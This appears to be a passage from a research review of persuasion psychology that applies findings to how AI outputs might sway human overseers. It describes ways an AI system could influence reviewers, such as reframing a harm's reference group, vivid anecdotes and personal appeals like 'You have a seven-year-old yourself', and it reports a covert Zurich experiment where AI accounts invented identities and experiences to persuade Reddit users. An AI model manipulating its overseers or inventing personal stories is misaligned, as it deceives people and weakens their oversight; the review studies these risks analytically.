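Kogut and Ritov attributed the stronger response to a single identified child to distress. In their second experiment, students rated how worried, upset and sad they felt on a seven-point scale. The average was 5.3 for one identified child, 3.96 for one unidentified child and 4.4 for a group of children, whether identified or not. Students who felt more distressed offered more money (r = .30), and when the researchers adjusted for distress, the special advantage of a single identified child was no longer statistically significant (p = .077, compared with .009 before). Ratings of sympathy and compassion did not show this pattern.

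This evidence is weaker than it looks because students rated their distress after deciding how much to give. Someone who had just offered a large sum might report more distress to match. In the real-money experiment, the distress ratings came first, and the correlation persisted but was smaller (r = .23).

Sabato and Kogut (2021), in *Happy to help—if it's not too sad*, changed people's moods. People gave more to identified victims than to unidentified ones when put in a bad mood, but not when put in a good mood. That fits an emotional explanation, since a good mood could blunt distress about the victim.

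*Victim identifiability, number of victims, and unit asking in charitable giving* describes a series of experiments in which a child's picture or story generally made people feel more but did not make them willing to donate more. In one experiment, people read either a description of a hospital's work or a personal letter from parents to a child with cancer. Those who read the letter felt stronger emotions but were less willing to donate. A researcher who measured only how overseers felt about Maria's story could therefore draw the wrong conclusion about what they would do.

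Strong feelings do not always favor the person described. *Mental Imagery, Impact, and Affect* notes that identifying victims can reduce help when readers blame them for their situation. Kogut and Ritov cite related work in which people punished a wrongdoer more harshly once it was settled who the wrongdoer was, though they learned nothing else about that person.

Proportions could explain the effect without emotion. People judge how serious a harm is by comparing the victims with a reference group, the set of people they are drawn from, so ten deaths in a town of 200 seem worse than ten deaths in a country of many millions. Small and colleagues note that an identified victim is a reference group of one, so helping her solves 100% of the problem. This could explain why people gave less to Rokia when they also saw the figures, which made her one victim among millions.

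Differences in proportion cannot explain Kogut and Ritov's results, because the researchers kept the proportion constant by telling students that the drug would go to all eight children or to none. Small and colleagues likewise conclude that proportions account for only part of the effect.

An AI system could change the reference group without naming anyone. Suppose the 40 people harmed by the insulin update are all among the 80 users who take half-unit doses. The system could say that the update harmed 40 of 10,000 users or that it harmed half of the users on half-unit doses. Both descriptions are true, but the second sounds far more alarming.

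A donor may think that $2 will make a real difference to Rokia but almost none in a famine. Small and colleagues acknowledge that this "drop in the bucket" feeling could explain the low gifts in their third experiment. However, when Erlandsson, Björklund and Bäckström (2015) compared several kinds of helping, they linked perceived impact to the effect of proportions, and emotional reactions to the effect of identified victims. Donors who believe a gift will be effective tend to give more, but experiments that tried to strengthen this belief have changed giving little on average.

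Guilt is harder to test, because a person who gives out of concern and a person who gives to avoid feeling bad both hand over the money. Vu, Molho and colleagues (2023), in *Giving (in) to help an identified person*, separated them with a game in which people could avoid finding out what their choice would do. Each participant chose between two options:

| Option | Participant receives | Child in need receives |
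|---|---|---|
| A | 60 pence | 10 pence |
| B | 50 pence | 50 pence |

Some participants saw the whole table. Others saw only their own payments and knew there was an even chance that the child's payments were reversed, which would make option A better for everyone. They could find out for free by clicking a button. Someone who cares about the child should click, but someone who gives only to avoid guilt can take the extra 10 pence without finding out whether the child gets less as a result. If identified children attract money mainly through guilt, their advantage should shrink when people can use ignorance as an excuse.

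The study was a registered report, so the journal reviewed the plan before the researchers collected the data. It included 3,671 people in two experiments (3,502 after attention checks), and the donations were real. Many people used the excuse, and more than half of those who could click did not. In the second experiment, 93% of people chose the generous option for an unidentified child when the payments were visible, compared with 66% when the payments were hidden and the two parties' interests conflicted.

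Identifying the child made no reliable difference to these results. The first experiment varied only whether the child had already been chosen. When payments were visible, 93% of participants chose the generous option if the child had been chosen and 92% did if not. In the second experiment, participants in the identified version saw the child's photograph and learned the child's name, age, gender and nationality; 91% were generous, compared with 93% for the unidentified child. Because neither experiment found an identifiable victim effect, they could not show whether guilt drives it.

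Vu and colleagues suspect a ceiling effect. When 93% of people are already generous, a photograph can hardly raise the number. This is a fair point about the visible payments, but the hidden payments left plenty of room for an increase. In the second experiment, the figures for hidden payments were 64% for the identified child and 66% for the unidentified one. In the first, they were 65% for the chosen child and either 56% or 59% for the other (Vu and colleagues report both figures). That difference was in the expected direction, but it was not significant in an exploratory test (p = .061).

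### What the combined studies show

In a 2016 meta-analysis, Lee and Feeley combined 41 effects from 22 experiments. The average effect of identifying a person was r = .05, or a d of about 0.10. At that size, a random person who reads about an identified individual has about a 53% chance of being more generous than a random person who reads the other version. The effect was most reliable for a photographed child who lived in poverty and bore little responsibility for it.

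Even this small average may be too high. *Revisiting the impact of singularity on the identified victim effect* (Majumder and colleagues, 2024) notes that the three studies in the set with the most statistical power all had effects close to zero. One of them had 12,802 participants and an r of .004, with a 95% interval of about −.013 to .021, which excludes .05.

The average can exceed the largest study's result because Lee and Feeley used a random-effects meta-analysis, which limits how much more weight a large study gets than a small one. This method assumes that the true effect varies from study to study, and gives each study a weight of 1 / (v + τ²), where v is the study's sampling variance and τ² is the variance of the true effects. If the true effects have a standard deviation of .1, a study of 100 people gets a weight of about 49 and a study of 12,802 people gets a weight of about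 99. The larger study has 128 times as many participants but only about twice the weight, so several small studies together can outweigh it.

That would be harmless if the small studies were a fair sample of those that researchers ran, but they may not be if journals prefer significant results. With 53 people per version, as in the experiment on Rokia, a difference is significant only if d is at least about 0.38. If the true effect is 0.10, every significant result in the expected direction from a study of that size will overstate it nearly fourfold or more, and the studies that would balance those results may never be published.

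Maier, Wong and Feldman (2023) reanalyzed Lee and Feeley's data with a method that tries to correct for this, called robust Bayesian meta-analysis. Nobody knows how many studies are missing or why, so the method fits many models with different assumptions. Some assume that the average effect is exactly zero and others estimate it. Some assume no publication bias, and the rest correct for it in one of two ways:

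- Selection models compare the numbers of significant and nonsignificant results. Suppose a model predicts equal numbers, but there are 40 significant results and only 10 nonsignificant ones. The best explanation within that model is that three-quarters of the nonsignificant results went unpublished, so each of the remaining ten has to stand for four.
- Regression models look at whether less precise studies have larger effects. Suppose studies with a standard error of .15 average r = .30, and studies with a standard error of .05 average r = .10. A straight line through these points reaches r = 0 at a standard error of zero, so the corrected estimate for a perfectly precise study is no effect.

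The method then weights each model by how well it predicted the data and averages the estimates. As Majumder and colleagues report, Maier, Wong and Feldman found moderate evidence of publication bias and a corrected average of r = .002, with a 95% interval from 0 to .004. They also found a Bayes factor of 14.93 in favor of no effect.

This Bayes factor means that the data were about 15 times as probable under the models with an average effect of zero as under the models with some other average. The probability that the average effect is zero also depends on what one believed before seeing the data. Someone who started at even odds should now be about 94% sure that it is zero, while someone who started 90% sure that it was not zero should now be about 62% sure that it is.

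The Bayes factor also depends on the effect sizes that the rival models predicted. If they predicted moderate effects, the data could favor zero even if the true r were .01, because .01 is closer to zero than to a moderate effect.

Replication Index's *Closer to Zero Does Not Mean Closer to the Truth* criticizes the method itself. By default, the method gives half of the starting probability to an average effect of exactly zero and, if there is an effect, treats small effects as more likely than large ones. Both assumptions can pull the estimate toward zero. The critique simulated 100 literatures in which the true average was d = 0.20, effects varied widely and only positive results were published. The method's average estimate was 0.065, and in 31 of the 100 cases it produced at least moderate evidence (a Bayes factor above 3) that the average effect was zero.

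This is a good reason not to take r = .002 literally. The interval from 0 to .004 is also suspiciously narrow. Estimating a simple correlation that precisely would take close to a million participants, and even 22 experiments as large as the biggest one would have fewer than 300,000. Some of the apparent precision must come from the weight the method places on an effect of exactly zero.

Still, the simulation is an extreme case, because it left out every negative result. The largest studies of identified victims have been published and found almost no effect, and their results need no correction for missing studies. It therefore seems safe to conclude that the average effect of identification on giving is smaller than .05, but not that it is zero in every situation.

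### The failed replications

Majumder and colleagues repeated Kogut and Ritov's second experiment with a far larger sample. They recruited 2,003 Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online task marketplace, and kept 1,835 after preregistered exclusions. Participants read about one sick child or eight and imagined that they had $5 to give. As in the original, some learned nothing about the children's identity, while others got names, ages and photographs. The researchers added versions in which participants were told the children were American or Russian.

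A single identified child had no special advantage in the full replication. The interaction between identity and number had a partial eta squared of .062 in the original study and .001 in the replication (p = .644). Distress did not follow the original pattern either. People who reported more distress were still willing to give more, but the photograph of a single child did not trigger that distress.

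Maier, Wong and Feldman also ran a new experiment based on the one by Small and colleagues. They found almost no difference between an identified victim and statistics, with a partial eta squared of .000 and a 95% interval up to .003. For two equal groups, that upper limit corresponds to about 0.11 standard deviations. The original experiments had partial eta squared values of .06 and .07, or roughly half a standard deviation for the simple comparison of two letters.

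The most obvious objection to these results is that people may give differently when the money is imaginary. This cannot explain the failure to replicate Kogut and Ritov's second experiment, because the gifts in the original were imaginary too. Vu and colleagues did not find the effect with real money either. In a peer review that lists mixed findings in this field, Feldman mentions a Swedish sample in which people said they were more willing to give to one victim than to several, but did not actually donate more. This is the opposite of what we would expect if the objection were right. The objection is stronger for the work of Small and colleagues, who did use real money.

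Majumder and colleagues raise another problem with their own measure, which capped answers at $5, whereas Kogut and Ritov let students name any amount. The average answer was about $3, but about 36% of those who read about identified American children chose the maximum, and some of them might have given more if they could. The scale still detected some differences. People offered less to Russian children than to identified (d = −0.24) or unidentified (d = −0.19) American children, so the scale should also have detected an identification effect of that size. Differences among the versions without Russian children were all below 0.06.

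The replication also used a different sample and slightly different materials. American online workers in 2019 may differ from Israeli students around 2005, and the original photographs were slightly blurred to make the children harder to recognize. Majumder and colleagues reply that other classic findings have held up with online workers. Sharp photographs might have worked better, but an effect that disappears when a picture is slightly blurred would be of little use for predicting how overseers respond to a written story about Maria.

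Side-by-side evaluation is not a plausible excuse either. Each participant in the replication saw only one version, just as in the original.

How closely a replication follows the original matters more. Majumder and colleagues call theirs a close replication and describe Maier, Wong and Feldman's experiment as a conceptual one, which tests the same idea with a changed procedure. When a conceptual replication fails, the original effect may still exist under the original conditions. A defender of the Rokia experiment can therefore reasonably ask for a repeat with the same letters, $5 in cash and a sealed envelope. FORRT's *The “identified victim” effect*, an entry in a public catalog of replications, lists only one attempt to repeat Kogut and Ritov's study, and the catalog has only one for Small and colleagues' study. Both attempts failed, and Feldman was involved in both.

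Other groups have reached similar results, though. Feldman lists three studies by Moche and Västfjäll (2021), with 1,508 participants from several countries, in which identification had no overall effect on any measure. Västfjäll had earlier co-written *Compassion Fade* (Västfjäll and colleagues, 2014), which argues that one person with a name and a face holds attention better than a group. A more recent review of research on charitable giving, summarized in UK Fundraising's *New study screens charitable giving research for findings that actually replicate*, listed the identifiable victim effect among the findings that do not hold up, citing field experiments and a registered report. If the review counted some of the same studies, it is not independent evidence against the effect.

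The evidence for a difference between one victim and many is more mixed. *Helping one or helping many?*, a meta-analysis of 41 studies with 13,259 participants, found that people responded less as the number of victims grew. But *The elusive power of the individual victim* (Hart, Lane and Chinn, 2018) found no difference between appeals about one victim and appeals about many. Even if people do care less about each victim as the number grows, they are responding to the number, so a plain statistic about one person would have the same advantage over one about many.

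### From donations to judgments about AI outputs

Donors decide how much they care about a problem and what they will give up to help, but nobody asks them to judge whether the letter is accurate. A manager could be upset by Maria's story and still notice that the stated dose is wrong, or feel nothing and miss the error. So neither r = .05 nor r = .002 is an estimate of how the story would affect error-finding, and a failed replication with donors does not prove that reviewers are unaffected by such stories.

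Approving an update is closer to giving, because the manager also has to weigh harm to strangers. If an effect of r = .05 carried over and managers approved half of all updates, about 52.5% would approve after reading about unidentified users and 47.5% after reading about an identified one. An experiment would need roughly 1,570 managers per version to have an 80% chance of detecting that gap. At r = .002, the gap would be 0.2 percentage points.

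The effect could be larger or smaller for approvals than for donations. Donors give up money when they act on their feelings, while a manager who delays an update may lose nothing personally, which could make it easier to follow a feeling. But managers have to justify their decisions to colleagues and usually see a statistic, and in the experiment on Rokia the statistic removed most of the effect. Hart, Lane and Chinn measured support for policies as well as donations, and found no advantage for a single victim there either. Their policy result is probably the closest of these to an approval decision, although they compared one victim with many rather than a story with a statistic.

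Kogut and Ritov cite two studies that deal with risk more directly. Redelmeier and Tversky (1990) found that physicians were more likely to order an extra test, and to recommend a risky therapy, when they considered an individual patient than when they considered a group. Physicians were therefore more cautious about the individual in one decision and less cautious in the other, so an identified case won't necessarily make an overseer more likely to refuse. Stapel and Velthuijsen (1996) reported that people who read vivid newspaper reports about car accidents rated their own chance of an accident higher than people who read dull reports. Diederik Stapel later admitted to fabricating data in other research, so this result should carry little weight unless independent researchers can replicate it.

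## Do vivid wording and anecdotes persuade more than plain wording and figures?

The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Lee Ross set out the classic account of vividness in their 1980 book *Human Inference*. They defined vivid information as concrete, emotionally interesting and close to the reader in time, in space or through the senses, and argued that it influences people more than abstract statements do. Smith and Shaffer (2000), in *Vividness Can Undermine or Enhance Message Processing*, list Nisbett and Ross's reasons: vivid information attracts more attention, people think about it more and go over it afterwards, and it comes to mind more easily later.

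In 1982, Taylor and Thompson reviewed experiments on whether vivid information persuades more than plain information and found little support for the idea. Blondé and Girandola (2016), in *Revealing the elusive effects of vividness*, quote their conclusion that the effect, at least as researchers had studied it until then, was "weak if existent at all".

The design of the experiments could partly explain why they gave little support to the idea that vividness persuades. Some compared a video with a printed text, which differ in much more than vividness. Participants in a laboratory also usually have one message to read and nothing else to do, so making it vivid does little to increase their attention. Vividness might matter more to a reviewer who is skimming 200 AI outputs in a morning. But as Smith and Shaffer point out, a weak manipulation of vividness should only bring results closer to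 zero, so it cannot explain why vivid messages sometimes persuaded people less than plain ones.

### Why people believe in vividness

Collins, Taylor, Wood and Thompson (1988) suggested that the vividness effect might be an illusion. In two experiments, which Blondé and Girandola summarize, people judged vivid messages to be more persuasive than plain ones, but the vivid messages changed attitudes no more than the plain ones did.

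The evidence for the second half of that finding is weak. Blondé and Girandola calculate an effect on attitudes of d = −0.11 from only 33 people, with a standard error of 0.34, so the true effect could be anywhere from about −0.8 to 0.6. The experiments therefore don't rule out an effect on attitudes, but they do show that people can believe a message has an influence that researchers fail to detect.

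This is a problem for studies that rely on asking overseers. A reviewer who says that Maria's story would sway most colleagues may only be repeating a common belief about stories. The same belief could affect training data if a company asks raters which of two answers is more persuasive. Raters may pick the vivid one because they expect it to work on other people, and the reward model would then learn what raters believe is persuasive.

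### Does ease of recall explain the effect?

People often judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, a shortcut psychologists call the availability heuristic. It suggests a simple explanation of how vividness could persuade people, which is that they remember vivid arguments more easily and base their conclusions on the arguments they remember.

Shedler and Manis (1986) tested whether vivid arguments persuade because they are easier to recall. According to Blondé and Girandola, adding photographs made the arguments easier to recall and also changed people's judgments. But in a statistical model of the data, people who remembered more of the illustrated arguments did not judge more in favor of them, so the photographs seem to have affected memory and judgment separately.

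A memory test is therefore a poor way to find out whether a story influenced an overseer. The manager might remember every detail about Maria and give them no weight, or forget her name and still feel uneasy about the update.

### Relevant and distracting details

Frey and Eagly (1993), in *Vividness can undermine the persuasiveness of messages*, tested the argument about attention by presenting vivid or plain messages on two social issues. When the messages seemed incidental and people were free to ignore them, people remembered less of the vivid messages and found them less persuasive, contrary to the researchers' prediction. Blondé and Girandola put this effect on attitudes at d = −0.46. The disadvantage disappeared when the researchers told people to pay careful attention.

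Frey and Eagly concluded that the colorful language and metaphors interfered with how people took in the arguments. Smith and Shaffer looked at the wording and suggested, more specifically, that an image could work against the argument it was meant to support. One message argued that airlines should not publicize terrorist threats, and the vivid version called the terrorists "foaming martyrs". A listener who imagines a foaming martyr boarding the plane probably wants to hear about the threat.

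To test this, Smith and Shaffer first gave 45 students one of three texts about smoking, drinking and weight. The plain text said that alcohol slows reactions and makes accidents more likely. One vivid text mentioned "bloody, bone-crushing accidents", an image that supports the argument. The other vivid text said that alcohol slows reactions "to a snail's pace", an equally vivid image that doesn't support the argument. Students who read the text with supporting images recalled 6.5 arguments on average, compared with 4.2 for each of the other two texts.

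Their second experiment, with 288 students, returned to the message about airlines. This time the researchers also varied the quality of the arguments. One of the weak arguments was that panicked passengers might be sick on the airport carpet. The relevant images included a "zit-faced Bozo" making prank calls, which supports the view that airlines should keep quiet about threats. These were the students' average attitudes toward the message's position, on a scale from 1 to 9:

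| Version | Weak arguments | Strong arguments | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 3.67 | 5.75 | 2.08 |
| Vivid, distracting images | 4.08 | 5.27 | 1.19 |
| Vivid, relevant images | 3.90 | 6.49 | 2.59 |

Distracting images reduced the difference in persuasiveness between strong and weak arguments by more than 40%. Readers responded less to the quality of the arguments, which resembles becoming less able to tell errors from correct work. An experiment that measured only average persuasion would have shown no effect, because the plain version and the version with distracting images were about equally persuasive when averaged over weak and strong arguments (4.71 and 4.68). Relevant images increased the difference between strong and weak arguments, mainly by making strong arguments more persuasive.

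The statistical support is uneven. The two vivid versions differed reliably from each other (p < .01), but across all students neither differed reliably from the plain one. Vividness had an effect among students who scored low on a questionnaire about how much they enjoy effortful thinking, but no detectable effect among those who scored high. That fits the earlier finding that vividness matters less when people pay close attention, although the difference between the two groups was not statistically significant (p < .09).

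Guadagno, Rhoads and Sagarin (2011) drew a similar distinction. As Blondé and Girandola explain it, "figural" vividness is in the argument itself and should help, while "ground" vividness is in the surroundings and should distract. In the insulin app example, "the screen showed 12 units where the correct dose was 8" is figural, and the dinner and the kitchen floor are ground. A manager who pictures the kitchen may not think to ask which doses the new rule rounds up.

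Even a relevant story may not persuade, because readers bring their own associations to it. *Detecting and explaining vividness effects in attitudinal judgments* (Kisielius and Sternthal, 1984) argues that the effect of vividness depends on how favorable the available information is, and reports experiments that support this. *Examining the Vividness Controversy* (Kisielius and Sternthal, 1986) uses the same idea to explain why vividness so often has no effect. If this idea is right, reading about Maria might make a manager who once had to recall a product over a rounding error more cautious, but make one who has dealt with many false alarms more skeptical.

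### The average effect

Blondé and Girandola combined 43 experiments with 7,575 participants, most of them students. Vivid messages changed attitudes more than plain ones, with an average d of 0.31 (95% interval 0.18 to 0.43). The effect on people's intentions was slightly larger, at 0.39 (0.23 to 0.56). These results give more support for an effect of vividness than the 1982 review did, and the average effect is clearly larger than that of identifying a victim.

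The estimates depend heavily on a few studies with very large effects. In one study of 118 people, which compared statistics with a personal story, the effect on intentions was d = 2.22. Without such outliers, the averages fall to 0.17 and 0.22. Blondé and Girandola consider the result robust because both averages are still significantly above zero. But the estimated size of the effect is not very robust, since it falls by almost half.

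Even the lower estimates may be too high. The researchers left out 30 of the 57 eligible articles because they could not get the full text or the necessary data. They also excluded nonsignificant results if the original report gave no averages, which removes small effects more often than large ones. The plots they used to check for publication bias were lopsided. They concluded that bias was unlikely because a formal test gave p = .07 for attitudes and p = .09 for intentions. But with so few studies, the test could easily miss a real bias, and values just above .05 are weak evidence against one.

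Blondé and Girandola also looked for conditions that make the effect larger or smaller:

- **Recall.** Vividness had larger effects in studies where people remembered more of the message. This rests on eight studies of attitudes and four of intentions. It also compares whole studies, which used different messages and memory tests, so it does not contradict Shedler and Manis's finding about individuals.
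- **Favorable thoughts.** The effect on attitudes was larger in studies where people wrote down more positive thoughts about the message, but only six studies measured this.
- **Topic.** The effect on attitudes was larger for positive topics, such as a product for sale, than for negative ones, such as a disease. Most warnings to overseers are about negative topics.
- **Testimonials.** Studies that compared testimonials with neutral information found larger effects on intentions than other studies did. Studies that compared concrete with abstract wording found smaller ones.

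Whether the vivid details were relevant to the argument made no significant difference, which appears to contradict Smith and Shaffer. But the estimate is imprecise, and relevant details could have raised the effect on attitudes by as much as 0.39 or lowered it by as much as 0.21. The analysis also counts Smith and Shaffer's second experiment only as a study of relevant details, although almost half of its vivid texts contained distracting ones. An experiment that randomly assigns people to relevant or distracting details is better evidence than a comparison between studies that differ in many other ways. Smith and Shaffer's explanation is still plausible, but it needs a large replication.

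### Why the average says little about one message

Even if a company accepts that vivid wording has an average effect of d = 0.31, it doesn't know what will happen when its AI system adds a vivid detail to a particular warning. O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021) address this problem in *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, which reanalyzes 30 meta-analyses of choices that writers face, such as whether to use humor or tell a story. For vividness they used Blondé and Girandola's data on attitudes, so their result is not independent evidence that the effect exists.

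The average effect of vividness on persuasion is r = .15, and the 95% confidence interval for that average is .09 to .21. The prediction interval, which shows where the effect of the next message is likely to fall, is wider, running from −.17 to .44. So the next vivid message could be much more persuasive than its plain version, or somewhat less.

The two intervals differ because of how they treat variation between messages. Let SE be the standard error of the average, and τ the standard deviation of the true effects of different messages. The intervals are approximately:

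confidence interval = average ± 2 × SE

prediction interval = average ± 2 × √(τ² + SE²)

More studies reduce SE but not τ. Here SE is about .03 and τ is about .15, so even thousands more studies would leave the prediction interval almost as wide. If the true effects follow a bell curve, vivid wording would make about one message in six less persuasive, and about one in six would have an effect larger than r = .30, twice the average. The outliers probably exaggerate the spread, but Frey and Eagly's results show that vividness can make a message less persuasive.

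The effects of most choices about how to write a message are similarly unpredictable. The median effect in the 30 meta-analyses was r = .10, and strong language had almost no average effect (r = .02). In 28 of the 30, the prediction interval included both positive and negative values. One of the two exceptions was the amount of evidence in a message. More evidence made messages moderately more persuasive on average (r = .23), with a prediction interval from .04 to .40.

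Specifying the audience or the type of message rarely makes the direction of the effect predictable. O'Keefe and Hoeken checked this where there were enough studies. With one such condition specified, 97% of the prediction intervals still included both positive and negative values, and with two conditions, 99% did. More detailed conditions might make the effects more consistent, but few researchers have tested them.

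Most persuasion experiments also use only one pair of messages. If a company showed 2,000 managers the long and short warnings about the insulin app, it would mostly learn about the effect of Maria's story, and very little about vivid warnings in general. It could learn more about vivid warnings by dividing the same managers among 50 matched pairs, each about a different product and problem.

### Stories and statistics

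Researchers also disagree about whether stories or statistics persuade more. *Narrative warmth and quantitative competence* (2019) cites two reviews that favored stories, but also a meta-analysis and an experiment that favored statistics. In the data that O'Keefe and Hoeken used, statistics had a tiny, non-significant advantage (r = .04), and the prediction interval ran from −.31 to .39, so a new study could favor either. The vividness meta-analysis contains three direct comparisons, with effects of −0.08, 0.12 and 2.22, where positive values favor stories.

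The answer may depend on the decision. A 2020 meta-analysis by Freling and colleagues, summarized in *Narrative visualizations* (2025), found that anecdotes can persuade more than statistics on health topics, especially when the threat is serious or the decision is personal. The insulin update involves a serious threat to health, but the manager is deciding for other people, so Maria's story would probably sway the manager less than it would a patient choosing an insulin app.

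These comparisons give each group only one kind of evidence, but overseers usually see both. When donors to Rokia also saw statistics, her story lost most of its advantage, but medical experiments suggest that anecdotes can still sway people who have the numbers. *Anecdotes impact medical decisions even when presented with statistical information* (2024) asked people about vitamin B-12 injections for chronic headaches. Some saw only a statistical summary, and others also saw an anecdote about a success or a failure, which affected their decisions. The researchers note that the negative anecdote added no information to the summary, so someone relying on the statistics should have ignored it.

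*Making decisions in a complex information environment* (2013) describes an experiment by Fagerlin and colleagues in which two groups saw identical statistics on how well treatments worked, but one group read more representative anecdotes than the other. The groups made different choices. The AI system's warning about the insulin app is an extreme case of unrepresentative anecdotes, because it describes only Maria, who was harmed. If the update harms 40 of 10,000 users, a representative set of stories would include 249 about unharmed users for every one like hers.

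People seem to generalize readily from small samples. *When and why do people act on flawed science?* (2021) describes a classic study by Borgida and Nisbett in which recommendations from a handful of students influenced which courses undergraduates chose, while average ratings from hundreds of students did not. The paper also reports that anecdotes have influenced practitioners in health care and education, but notes that some researchers doubt that anecdotes generally persuade more than statistics.

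A result by Rodriguez and colleagues is more worrying for reviewers who look for errors. *Narrative visualizations* reports that people were less likely to notice a flawed conclusion in a media report about a scientific study when the report contained an anecdote. But it also says that people often become inured to anecdotes after seeing many. Someone who reviews hundreds of AI outputs a week might learn to skip the stories, so an experiment that shows each person one story could overstate the effect on experienced reviewers.

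### Reading on Monday, deciding on Friday

Almost all of these experiments measure people's opinions soon after they read a message, but many decisions come days later. In a study by Reyes, Thompson and Bower (1980), as summarized by Blondé and Girandola, vividness influenced judgments only after a delay.

Graeber, Roth and Zimmermann (2024) found a similar pattern in *Stories, Statistics, and Memory*. They gave people stories or statistics and measured their beliefs immediately and a day later. After a day, the influence of the statistics had fallen by 73% and that of the stories by 32%. The researchers attribute the difference to the way a question prompts memory. For example, a question about an insulin app has more in common with a story about someone using one than with a percentage.

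Suppose a manager reads a file about the insulin update on Monday and has to decide on Friday whether to release it. According to the file, the update fixes an old bug that harms 100 of 10,000 users but adds the rounding error, which harms 40. The file also includes Maria's story. Before reading, the manager rates the case for release at 50 on a scale from 0 to 100. The figures raise the rating by 20 points and the story lowers it by 10, so on Monday the manager rates the case at 60 and leans toward release.

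If both influences fade as they did in the experiments, by Tuesday the figures add about 5 points (27% of 20) and the story subtracts about 7 (68% of 10). The rating has dropped to about 49, so the manager now leans slightly against release without having learned anything new. The experiments covered only one day, so the rating on Friday is a guess. If the fading stops on Tuesday, the rating stays at 49. If it continues at the same daily rate, by Friday the figures add almost nothing and the story subtracts about 2 points, which puts the rating at 48.

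At these fading rates, the story outweighs the figures after a day unless the figures were at least two and a half times as influential to begin with, so the manager does not have to find the story very convincing. But this calculation assumes that the manager decides from memory. Reopening the file on Friday should restore most of the figures' influence, and an overseer can usually do that.

### Evidence from an online forum

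Laboratory participants read what researchers give them, often about topics they don't care about. Reddit's ChangeMyView forum is a more natural setting. People post an opinion there and invite others to argue against it. If a comment changes the poster's mind, the poster replies with a delta symbol (Δ).

In *ARGUS*, Nabhani, Pianzola and colleagues (2026) used these symbols to study whether stories persuade. Seven students read 620 posts and comments and judged whether each contained a story. They also split up the rating of features such as suspense. The researchers trained language models on these judgments and applied them to 963,253 comments from 2013 to 2015.

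Comments that more closely resembled stories earned more deltas. An increase of one standard deviation in this resemblance went with 57% higher odds of a delta, after adjusting for comment length and differences between users. Only about 1% of comments earn a delta, so this is roughly a rise from 1% to 1.6%.

Curiosity and suspense mattered more than the features that make Maria memorable. Each standard deviation increase in how curious a comment made readers about missing details of past events went with 82% higher odds of a delta. The increase was 16% for suspense and only 3% for clearly defined characters who drive the action. Surprise went with fewer deltas when the researchers used a graded score, but with more deltas when they recorded only whether it was present. These features tend to occur together in stories, so the estimates for each one are less reliable than the overall result.

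Two earlier studies of the same forum found a weaker link between stories and deltas, or none. Nabhani and colleagues think their graded measure captures more than simply dividing comments into stories and non-stories. But the simple division also showed a clear link in their data, with 86% higher odds of a delta for stories. The studies' results must therefore differ for at least one other reason, such as how the models recognized stories.

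The larger problem is that stories were not randomly assigned to comments. People may tell a story when they have relevant experience, and that experience can be a good reason to change one's mind. For example, someone who says that "be yourself" was useful advice before a date has given a counterexample to the claim that the advice is never useful. Stories may also be more common on personal topics, where opinions could be easier to change. The dataset also includes almost every comment, so many comments without stories may be brief questions or jokes not meant to persuade. Adjusting for comment length only partly corrects for this. The study shows that stories and changed minds are correlated on this forum, but not that adding a story to an argument would change more minds.

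Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich ran a secret experiment in which AI accounts argued with the forum's users. The comments became public after the moderators disclosed the experiment, and Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) analyzed 1,532 of them in *How Far Did They Go?*. In 43.8% of these comments, the AI used a vivid, emotional or recent case as implicit evidence of how common something was. In 20.4%, it drew a general conclusion from a few cases.

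These figures describe what the AI wrote, but Jaidka and Ahmed did not test whether comments with vivid cases earned more deltas. They also did not count vivid cases in human comments from the same threads, so it is unclear whether the AI used them more than people do. A language model assigned the labels, and two human annotators agreed with its labels for vivid cases 96% and 92% of the time. However, the researchers had used the same examples to improve the labeling instructions, so accuracy on other comments is probably lower.

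For each post, the experiment's system wrote 16 possible comments, and an AI judge chose one. Vivid cases may therefore be common partly because the judge predicted they would persuade people, and it may have overrated them as the participants in 1988 did.

Many of the cases were also invented. In 42.9% of the comments, the AI claimed an identity or experience of its own. One comment claimed to be from someone who worked in tech and had talked with construction workers who understood social issues better than most political analysts. Unlike a person's account of a real experience, an invented story isn't even evidence that something happened once, however typical it sounds. A manager who reads about Maria therefore needs to know whether the AI system found her in the test records or made her up.

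## Does AI output gain influence by addressing the reader personally?

The long warning about the insulin app ended by telling the manager, "You have a seven-year-old yourself." An AI system can make its output personal in at least three ways, and most experiments test only one of them. It can tailor a message to a profile it already has, as in that remark. It can adapt during a conversation, for example by answering the manager's objection that the release is already late. Or it can appeal to the manager's feelings about the AI itself, for example by saying "I would hate to lose your trust over this." Tailoring and adapting use information about the reader that may be relevant to the decision, while an appeal to feelings about the AI is usually irrelevant to it.

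### Tailoring to a profile

Charity appeals are a convenient test of tailoring because researchers can measure donations as well as opinions. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026) ran two preregistered online experiments with 658 and 642 American adults. Each participant saw six short social media posts on one page, each asking for donations to a different cancer research charity. Participants could divide a ten-cent bonus among the charities or keep it. People wrote three of the posts, and GPT-4.5, an OpenAI language model, wrote the other three. Each set of three contained one generic post, one tailored to the participant and one tailored to somebody very different.

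The profile covered age, gender, political leaning and religiosity. An older, religious, right-leaning man would see one post tailored to people like him and another tailored to young, left-leaning, non-religious women. The wrongly tailored post is a useful control. If it had raised as much money as the correctly tailored one, any benefit could not have come from matching the reader.

In the first experiment, tailored posts did not raise significantly more money than generic ones. In the second, they received 13.7% of the bonus on average, compared with 11.1% for generic posts and 11.0% for wrongly tailored ones. Tailored posts raised 23% more than generic ones, but the effect was small (d = 0.12), amounting to about a quarter of a cent from a ten-cent bonus.

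Caffier and colleagues think tailoring worked better in their second experiment because the human writers knew their readers better. In the first experiment, 16 students trained in behavioral science wrote for every kind of reader. In the second, 164 members of the public wrote for people like themselves and competed for $10 prizes. Both experiments used the same AI posts, so if the researchers are right, most of the improvement should come from the human posts. But they found no significant difference between human and AI posts in how much tailoring helped, so chance is also a plausible explanation.

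Participants also rated each post's persuasiveness on a seven-point scale. For AI posts in the second experiment, correct tailoring made almost no difference (4.93, compared with 4.94 for generic posts), while wrong tailoring lowered the rating to 4.55. Wrong tailoring lowered ratings of AI posts by a similar amount in the first experiment (d = 0.34 compared with generic posts). It did not significantly lower the ratings of human posts in either experiment, perhaps because GPT-4.5 followed the profile more closely than the human writers did. An AI system with an outdated profile of the reader might therefore write a more persuasive warning if it left out personal details.

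The penalty for wrong tailoring was less consistent when measured in money. Wrongly tailored posts received less money than correctly tailored ones in both experiments, but in the second they received about as much as generic posts.

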